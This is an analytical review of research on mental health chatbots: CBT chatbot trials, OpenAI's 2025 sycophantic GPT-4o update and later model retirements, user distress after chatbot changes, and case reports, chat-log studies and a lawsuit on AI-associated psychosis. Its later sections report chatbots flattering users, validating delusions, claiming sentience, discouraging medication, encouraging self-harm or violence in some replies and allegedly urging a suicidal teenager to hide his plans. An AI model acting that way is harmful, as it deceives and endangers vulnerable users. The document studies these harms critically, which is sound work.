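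In the Swedish trial *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026), Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring tested a language model as a substitute for only the therapist's written feedback. They assigned 263 adults to one of several versions of a nine-week online course or to a waiting list. Some participants received written feedback on their exercises from a human, and others received feedback drafted by a language model and checked by a psychologist, who approved every draft unchanged.

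People who took the course ended 13.6 points below the waiting list on a 68-point scale of social anxiety, a large effect. Those with AI feedback scored 1.2 points worse than those with human feedback, but the margin of error extended to 5.9 points, beyond the researchers' acceptable limit of 3.3, so they could not conclude that AI feedback was as good. A further group took the course with no feedback and did about as well as those who received it, so most of the improvement may have come from the exercises themselves.

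*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller Chinese trial in which 90 anxious young adults received four weeks of CBT from either a chatbot or trained students posing as one, or received no intervention. Neither form of CBT worked better than no intervention. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so its failure is poor evidence about current models.

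### Why treatment needs some engagement

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) introduced the chatbot Woebot in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*. They wrote that online CBT worked but that people did not stick with it, and they offered conversation as a possible remedy. For these developers, engagement was a clinical problem before it was a commercial one, because patients who abandon a digital treatment can't benefit from the exercises they never reach.

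A trial of the chatbot Limbic Care tested that remedy unusually directly. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 540 adults with anxiety or depression either the chatbot or a digital workbook with the same CBT curriculum. They encouraged participants to use their assigned tool four times a week for six weeks, or 24 times in all, but did not pay them to use it. Participants opened the chatbot 9.6 times on average, compared with 3.9 for the workbook, and spent a total of 61 minutes on it, compared with 16.

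The group with nearly four times as much use got no more relief than the other. Depression fell by 2.7 points in both groups. Anxiety fell by 2.5 points with the chatbot and 3.1 with the workbook, which was not a significant difference. The trial had no untreated group, so some or all of the improvement may have been natural recovery.

Yet within each group, people who spent longer on the material improved faster. Shoshani and colleagues also found that Kai users who sent more messages had larger reductions in anxiety and depression. These correlations don't prove that more engagement means more benefit, because people chose how much to use the app, and some may have kept going because they already felt better. When McFadyen and colleagues raised use by random assignment, they found no extra benefit. Perhaps the first few exercises help and later minutes add little, or perhaps much of the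 added time went on conversation rather than treatment. Similarly, in Kuta's trial, 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all their sessions, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, but the ChatGPT group improved no more.

The loneliest students used Kai for about 124 minutes a week, twice as long as the least lonely, and lonelier students also benefited more. Shoshani and colleagues think the extra use explains the extra benefit, but they caution that relying heavily on a chatbot could discourage people from seeking out others.

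### Courses that end

The Swedish course had nine modules, so a patient who stopped after the ninth had succeeded, while one who stopped after the second had dropped out. An open-ended chatbot has no set endpoint, so its developer has little basis for treating any user's departure as a success.

Kai's results suggest that the benefits of a 12-week course can last after it ends, since the students' scores were no worse three months later. However, about a third of students did not answer that last survey, and three-quarters of Kai users had said they wanted to keep using it.

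When people use a chatbot less, measuring their symptoms makes it easier to tell whether they are getting better. Use of Limbic Care fell from 21 minutes in the first week to 5 in the last, which would alarm a company that tracks only engagement. McFadyen and colleagues also collected symptom scores every week, so they could see that participants were improving as their use declined. Treatment for the man with OCD would likewise aim for him to ask fewer questions and eventually none.

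A chatbot tested in a fixed-length trial can still be designed for indefinite use, though. The Flourish trial lasted six weeks, but the app rewards users with badges and a streak counter, neither of which has a natural end point. Trials among students have run from about seven days to 16 weeks, according to *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 review. These trials are too short to show what happens to someone who is still talking to the chatbot a year later.

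### What carries over to general-purpose chatbots

Researchers excluded many of the people for whom a bad reply would matter most. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of self-harm. The Kai trial excluded people with psychosis or acute suicidality and anyone taking psychiatric medication. These precautions are sensible, but most of the chatbot users in Varadarajan's survey were already in treatment, and many had been suicidal. Screening also doesn't remove all the risk. Hlynsson and colleagues turned away people at significant risk of suicide, but 11 participants still reported suicidal thoughts at the end.

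Supervision would be even harder to reproduce. Licensed clinicians reviewed Kai's flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that no serious adverse events occurred and that brief increases in distress were about as rare with Kai (4 of 336 students) as in group therapy (5 of 331). These results are reassuring, but they apply to Kai under clinical supervision. Giving the same review to every ChatGPT conversation that shows signs of suicidal intent would take an enormous clinical staff.

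The average benefit is also smaller and less consistent than the benefit reported for Therabot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) pooled trials of CBT chatbots and found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations in depression but almost no reduction in anxiety. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* found no clear advantage from the chatbot Wysa for patients waiting for NHS therapy. Depression scores changed by 2.6 points with or without it, but only 76 people entered the trial and 30 of them were lost to follow-up.

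Developers ran or helped to run the trials of Therabot, Flourish, Limbic Care and Woebot. They have reasons to want good results, and they choose what the chatbot is compared with, which can affect the results as much as the chatbot itself. Their findings aren't always favourable, as the Limbic Care trial shows, but independent teams have not yet replicated most of those that are.

Kuta's trial is the most direct evidence here about ChatGPT, and it is mildly encouraging for adults who are not in psychiatric treatment. However, its participants had nine scheduled sessions, two reminder emails a week and an end date, unlike someone who starts out using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and gradually begins to confide in it.

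## What happened when companies changed a chatbot people relied on

When a company changes a chatbot already in use, the change affects people who, unlike most trial participants, chose the chatbot themselves. Some have confided in it for a year. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment because they didn't arrange it but can study what followed. OpenAI made three large changes to ChatGPT between April 2025 and February 2026.

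### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, made it ChatGPT's default model and revised it several times. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a version that flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a new reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users were rating replies to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues later conjectured that raters favour agreement most in this situation. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

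Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving different versions of the chatbot to different groups of users and comparing the results. The new version did well in the test, which looked at ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Four employees told the New York Times that users of this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

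OpenAI wrote that when staff tried HH by hand, some expert testers found its behaviour slightly "off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, which is worse than missing a vague one. On either account, the company released HH because the users who tested it liked it, a decision OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

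OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI admitted that it should have treated personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and promised to do so in future even when A/B test results looked good.

In this episode, OpenAI counted return visits in favour of a more sycophantic model when choosing what to release, though there is no sign that it trained the model on them. The company also wasted a good opportunity to study how sycophancy affects users. A/B tests normally assign users at random, so OpenAI probably had two comparable groups, one of them using a much more sycophantic chatbot. It learned which version people preferred and returned to, but has reported nothing about how either group was doing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries,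 it also wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress at the time.

Once HH reached everyone, the most vocal users hated it. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The software developer Simon Willison criticised that post as "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller one that followed on 2 May (Willison, 2025).

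The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it to preserve improvements in mathematics, science and coding. HH had lasted about four days, whereas the March version went back to hundreds of millions of people. If sycophancy harmed users that spring, much of the exposure probably came from the March version, even though it caused less outcry. Public complaints expose flattery that makes a company look ridiculous much more reliably than flattery that people enjoy.

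### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Stanford psychiatrists working with the charity Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. One of the psychiatrists, Nina Vasan, told the Times that it still couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

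Many users felt the change as a loss. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. An interviewee in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), who recalled the shock of that August, named emotional dependence on ChatGPT as the biggest concern.

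Some of the anger was about control. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to contain claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but they weren't significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Restoring that choice might therefore have addressed the complaints about rights without doing much for users who were grieving.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying users, so people who were attached to it needed a subscription to keep it. A user of a companion chatbot, quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), described renewing a paid plan "because losing access felt unbearable". A company that measures satisfaction by renewals would count this user as satisfied. There is no evidence that OpenAI restored GPT-4o to exploit such feelings.

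In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could override users' restored choice of model and switch to another in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. This seems a reasonable compromise, since it keeps the familiar personality for ordinary talk and brings in a safer model when someone may be in danger. But it also means that attached users could lose the model they relied on just when the conversation became painful.

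In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". That month, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot's personality in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

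Critics can fairly say that within about ten weeks of launching the safer manner, the company was under commercial pressure to move away from it. The sequence of events doesn't show that the later models were as sycophantic as GPT-4o, because a company may be able to adjust a model's tone while still training it not to give in to users on matters of fact or danger.

### Was the new model colder?

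Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint with 14 scripted conversations about distress or companionship. They ran each one five times with GPT-4o, the intermediate model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored the 2,100 replies. The models' average empathy scores ranged from 8.73 to 8.83 out of ten and did not differ significantly.

The score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice better left to a professional, and it scored lower for safe advice (9.28 against 9.70). Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken greater alertness for reduced empathy.

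Their test can't quite show that critics imagined the newer model's coldness. The researchers instructed every model to "be warm", which may have removed the difference users were complaining about. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model in its family, and the scoring tool came from the researchers' own company. An empathy rubric also can't measure the loss of a particular manner that someone had known for a year. The study is better evidence that the newer model noticed danger.

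Even when users are right that a chatbot has become colder, their complaints don't show that the change harmed them. If GPT-5 had stopped reassuring the man with OCD, he might well have called it heartless and demanded the old model back, even though the change would probably have been better for him.

### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some people, but pointed to the new personality controls and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage included free users, most of whom couldn't select the model, it understated GPT-4o's share among those who could. The figure also doesn't measure how badly losing the model would affect the people who used it.

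Protest on X peaked around the retirement. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28.2% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46.3% called for OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, and 42.1% called for access. Only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts and has not finished checking its reliability, so the exact percentages are provisional.

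People who moved to a newer model could lose that one too. OpenAI had shaped GPT-5.1 partly in response to complaints about GPT-4o's removal, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who switched to GPT-5.1 when GPT-4o disappeared had 26 days with it. Software developers could still use GPT-4o, but Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the version that had followed ChatGPT's updates.

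Some users reported changes that no company had announced. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of discussions about models included complaints of "personality drift" within supposedly stable versions. Some of this may be ordinary variation between replies. But OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to be subtle and so had not announced it in advance, which gave users reason to be suspicious.

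### Measuring distress across many changes

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked beyond OpenAI, compiling 30 changes that companies made to chatbots people used for companionship between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models and tighter content rules. For 19 of these changes, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after. Software checked each post for signs of distress, and the researchers used unrelated forums, such as one about films, to adjust for wider shifts in mood.

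After a company changed a chatbot, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by an average of 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by an average of 11.5%. The second estimate is less certain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Suicidal expression rose more when a company removed something that sustained the relationship, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o, than when it left such features in place, with a 46% difference in the odds. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model. Several of these differences shrank over the following two weeks.

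These figures describe posts rather than people, so if a change leads unhappy users to post more and contented users to post less, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody's health has changed. The classifiers rely on words and short phrases, so they may misclassify a post saying that a company killed the writer's companion. Do and colleagues generally included only changes that had provoked a documented bad reaction or cut off access completely.

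OpenAI didn't randomly choose who lost GPT-4o, and no public study has followed a comparable group who kept it. The people who posted were a small and unusually committed minority. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged nearly ten posts each, and Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. Someone who slept better after losing GPT-4o, or who stopped confiding in a chatbot, had little reason to join a protest. The posts can show that some people grieved and what they thought they had lost, but not how many users the change harmed or helped.

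People who are attached to a chatbot seem more likely to react badly when it changes, whether it is a companion app or a general-purpose chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of users' reactions to the switch to GPT-5 and to the companion app Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023. Replika users expressed more sadness and a stronger sense of loss. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to use language that suggested poor mental health.

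### What a developer owes to attached users

Some users can be harmed when a company keeps a chatbot's personality and others when it removes it, and they may be the same people. A promise never to disrupt users' relationships with a chatbot would also prevent many protective measures. Companies made half of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues studied at least partly for safety or legal compliance.

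A harmful chatbot personality is easiest to remove before anyone depends on it. OpenAI withdrew HH after four days, when hardly anyone could have come to rely on it. By the time the company replaced GPT-4o as the default, people had had more than a year to become attached. Testing before launch is therefore valuable not only because it can prevent the harm a bad model does while it is available, but also because it can prevent the harm of taking that model away from people who depend on it.

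Developers owe attached users at least some notice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, particularly among people who were more attached. Companies gave adequate notice in only 10 of the 30 cases. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in February 2026, a clear improvement on August 2025. A therapist closing a practice would usually be expected to do more, including helping patients find other care.

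Practical help is harder to get right. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship to a new one. OpenAI already lets organisations turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, as described in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. It would be odd to offer a gradual transition to organisations adapting their work but not to people grieving the loss of a chatbot.

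But archives and extra time can also prolong users' grief. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about the end of relationships with chatbots. Users who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One kept loading saved conversations into a chatbot to revive a companion, knowing that she would "glitch, and die again". People who ended the relationship themselves found it easier to move on, though they may already have been readier to leave. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 may have made this problem worse by showing users that a retirement could be undone if enough of them protested.

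Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore argue for explicit endings that give users a chance to look back and encourage them to turn to other people. Developers should probably offer a farewell but make it optional, since some people who said goodbye in Kirk's trial felt worse for it.

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality avoids imposing one manner on everyone, and OpenAI has gone furthest in offering that choice. But people who are harmed by constant validation may be the first to choose a personality that provides it. A developer could let users set the tone while keeping some behaviour fixed, such as disagreeing with a delusion or responding to suicidal thoughts. Users may still see this as interference, as many did when OpenAI began switching models during emotional conversations.

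The main objection to a gentle transition is that it prolongs exposure to a model the developer believes is less safe. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 190 days after GPT-5 replaced it as the default, and the people who still chose it probably included many of the most attached users. An OpenAI employee wrote publicly that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. That was cruel for grieving users to read, but his worry was reasonable, given how GPT-4o handled the self-harm conversation in Keeman and Keeman's test.

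The objection rules out requiring developers to keep a model available indefinitely. It is much weaker against requiring a fixed period of notice, during which the developer closes the old model to new users, applies its strongest safeguards and helps people find other support. The more dangerous the model, the shorter that period should be. The right length is mostly guesswork at present, but a developer could test it by giving randomly chosen groups different lengths of notice, within limits that clinicians considered safe, and asking everyone some weeks later how they were doing.

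## How individual harm unfolds: case reports, chat logs and court filings

Psychiatrists' published reports of harm from chatbots mostly concern psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality and may have delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence). Journalists call these cases "AI psychosis", but that isn't a diagnosis. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, prefer "AI-associated psychosis" for delusions that emerge alongside chatbot use, which is often intense (UCSF, 2026). This term leaves open whether the chatbot caused the delusions.

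### Reinforced delusions

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis. After a long stretch on call without sleep, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him. As she kept pressing it through another sleepless night, it listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

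The proposed mechanism is a loop in which the user suggests something and the chatbot agrees and adds a detail, giving the user something new to believe. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and hallucinations (plausible falsehoods).

### Nineteen people's chat logs

The most detailed evidence about such loops comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered an advertised survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model,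 it was mostly GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

After reading samples of every log, the researchers settled on 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A language model then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted only scores above a cutoff, which they set higher for the most serious codes.

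The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages and implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. All 19 users at some point wrote as though the chatbot were sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

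After a romantic message, the conversation also continued for more than twice as long on average, even when the researchers accounted for the conversation's length up to that point. Romance may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic in conversations that would have been long anyway. If romance kept people talking, a company that selected models for longer conversations would also be selecting for romantic messages.

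Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Within the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged their pain 66.2% of the time, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards other people, discouraging violence after 16.7% of them and encouraging it after 33.3%.

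Some of the other percentages are probably too high. Human raters checked 280 randomly chosen pairings of a message and a code and found 25 matches, whereas the language model had found 49. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent and removed the false alarms, but they couldn't recover messages it had missed. The study's best-known result, that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, depends on a broad definition that includes summarising what the user has just said, which therapists also do.

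### Whether the user or the chatbot drives the delusion

A chatbot might merely echo a user who was becoming ill anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this possibility on the logs of 19 users from the same project. They modelled the odds that a user's next message would endorse a delusion as

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \alpha + \beta_C z_C + \beta_U z_U$$

where α reflects the user's usual rate. $z_C$ adds up the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and $z_U$ adds up the user's own, with each message counting for less as the conversation moves on. The two β values measure how strongly each history pushes the user towards another delusional message. A matching equation covers the chatbot's replies. When the researchers removed the chatbot's history from the user's equation, the model fitted the logs significantly worse.

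| Direction of influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average push across the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average effect, 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional reply. This fits how language models work, because a model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Once ChatGPT had treated the dead brother's digital self as something to look for, its later replies could build on that premise. Training a chatbot not to agree with users might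 therefore leave much of the problem in place if it still can't correct its own mistakes.

The analysis shows that one kind of message helps to predict another, but it doesn't prove that one influences the other, and an experiment that could settle the question would be unethical. A person becoming manic over several sleepless nights may write more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replies. Coding errors could also create a false appearance of influence. If the software misses a delusion in a user's message but catches it in the chatbot's reply, the reply will help to predict the user's next message without having affected the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores such errors.

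### Withdrawal, refused treatment and reassurance

Chatbots can also come between patients and the people trying to help them. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in his first psychotic episode who hardly improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic. His parents noticed that he was increasingly secretive. He spent most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me". The chatbot probably came between him and his parents and doctors because they had to disagree with him about his illness and it didn't. It repeatedly validated his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

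His doctors avoided arguing about whether Noah was right. They told him that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, switched him to a monthly injection, and helped him make an in-person group his main source of support. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he became disappointed with the chatbot for misleading him.

A chatbot can delay care by describing symptoms in flattering terms. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) examines the chat transcript of a man in his thirties who had taken several recreational drugs and then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected. When he asked GPT-4o what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care, so it treated his question as evidence that he was well. GPT-4o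 also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed, and he initially refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

ChatGPT also gave him good advice in the transcript. It told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode, and that the chatbot was one of several influences on how it developed.

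Compulsive reassurance-seeking is harder to find in clinical records, perhaps because no single reply looks dangerous. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how risk builds up in chatbot use, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people among the harms that can develop even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Reassurance-seeking becomes compulsive because the relief is brief and the doubt returns, as with the man who asks about the cyclist. Barkhuff's forum posts, such as the one from the person who had started asking ChatGPT instead of friends, remain the clearest documentation, but they are anonymous, and no clinician examined the people who wrote them.

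### The complaint over Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman and submitted his conversations with ChatGPT as evidence. Their claims remain allegations.

According to the Raines, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started telling it about suicidal thoughts in November. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively at first, but began giving him information about suicide methods in January. In March he attempted suicide, and told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice the signs. Days later, he wrote that he wanted his family to find evidence of his plans and intervene. The Raines allege that ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence hidden.

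The Raines also allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother and told him that his brother had seen only the side of him that Adam chose to show. They claim that when he worried his parents would feel guilty if he died, its reply weakened that reason for staying alive. They say he had relied on his family, especially his brother, but pulled away from them over these months. If this is right, ChatGPT increased the danger partly by becoming his only confidant, because his parents couldn't act on worries he shared only with it. The Raines further allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

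OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its warnings by giving harmless explanations, such as that he was building a character. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and told ChatGPT that people he reached out to ignored him.

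Much of what each side says could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and discourage a boy from talking to his mother in another. Complete logs would show how often each happened, in what order, and whether Adam or ChatGPT first brought up a fictional character. The roughly 100 referrals don't clearly favour OpenAI. They suggest that a safeguard kept working, but also that the conversations continued while the software repeatedly responded to signs of danger.

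The logs can't show whether Adam would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT. They are also weak evidence about his family, because a suicidal teenager may sincerely believe that everyone has ignored him when nobody has understood what he was trying to show them. His parents say he never told them he was suicidal.

### What hospital records add

Lawsuits and single case reports begin with someone who already suspects a chatbot. Searching a whole hospital's notes reduces this selection bias but doesn't remove it. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. The raters judged that chatbots had amplified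 existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had brought on new symptoms in only three previously healthy patients. In six others, AI had become the subject of the delusion.

Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Confiding in a chatbot may therefore be especially risky early in the illness. But doctors tend to take a fuller history when someone first becomes psychotic, and may look harder for a trigger, so they may notice chatbot use that they would miss in a patient they had known for years.

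The timing of the cases is also ambiguous. Twenty-four of the 28 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits that model's reputation for sycophancy. But more than half of the study period fell after the release, and ChatGPT was gaining users throughout.

Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of about 54,000 patients with mental illness. Futurism reported that they found 181 mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed, most commonly by worsening or consolidating delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, believes many more cases went undetected, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. This is likely, because doctors who never ask patients about chatbots will seldom record their use.

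### Judging cause from a single case

A psychotic episode that follows chatbot use proves little by its timing alone, because so many people use chatbots. If 20 in every 100,000 adults had a first episode each year (an invented rate), a billion weekly users would include 200,000 such people a year even if chatbots had no effect. Nearly all of them would have used a chatbot shortly before becoming ill. Some would have talked to it about their delusions, much as earlier patients included radio and television in theirs.

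Unlike a radio, a chatbot responds to its user. Pierre and colleagues concluded from their patient's logs that ChatGPT had helped to form her delusions, rather than only featuring in them. Her lack of sleep, stimulant medication and tendency towards magical thinking could have made her ill without it. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

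Prior vulnerability doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, since a trigger may matter most to someone already prone to illness. Some patients also have no obvious vulnerability. Danish psychiatrists have described a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, who became manic over eight weeks of intense conversation with ChatGPT. He believed he could predict the stock market on behalf of a secret resistance movement, and ChatGPT consistently encouraged him. He and his doctors are convinced the mania wouldn't have happened without the chatbot. This is among the strongest cases for a causal role, although he was also finishing a thesis while close relatives were seriously ill.

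When doctors suspect that a drug caused a reaction, they stop the drug to see whether the patient recovers, and occasionally restart it to see whether the reaction returns. Chatbot cases rarely allow such a clean test. The young man who talked to Noah cut back on the chatbot but also began reliable injections, and Shah and Morrin's patient lost access to ChatGPT while he was recovering from drugs and catching up on sleep. The woman who sought her brother relapsed after she returned to ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-5. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted stimulants and lost sleep while travelling, and Pierre and colleagues found that this time her delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

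Generalising from public cases is risky because lawyers have reason to choose clients with shocking transcripts, and reporters have reason to quote the worst lines. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. This suited their purpose, but it means their sample can't show how often intense chatbot use leads to delusions. They also had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. If the chatbots flattered those users just as much, flattery alone wouldn't explain who became ill.

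A reply can be unsafe whether or not it changes what the user does next. If ChatGPT did urge a suicidal boy to hide his plans from his family, that reply failed the standard of clinical safety.

### Accounts of benefit

The same chatbot may have kept other people alive. In Varadarajan's survey, most people who considered it very important to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges said that AI usually helped. The Danish psychiatrists also found patients who used chatbots in possibly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

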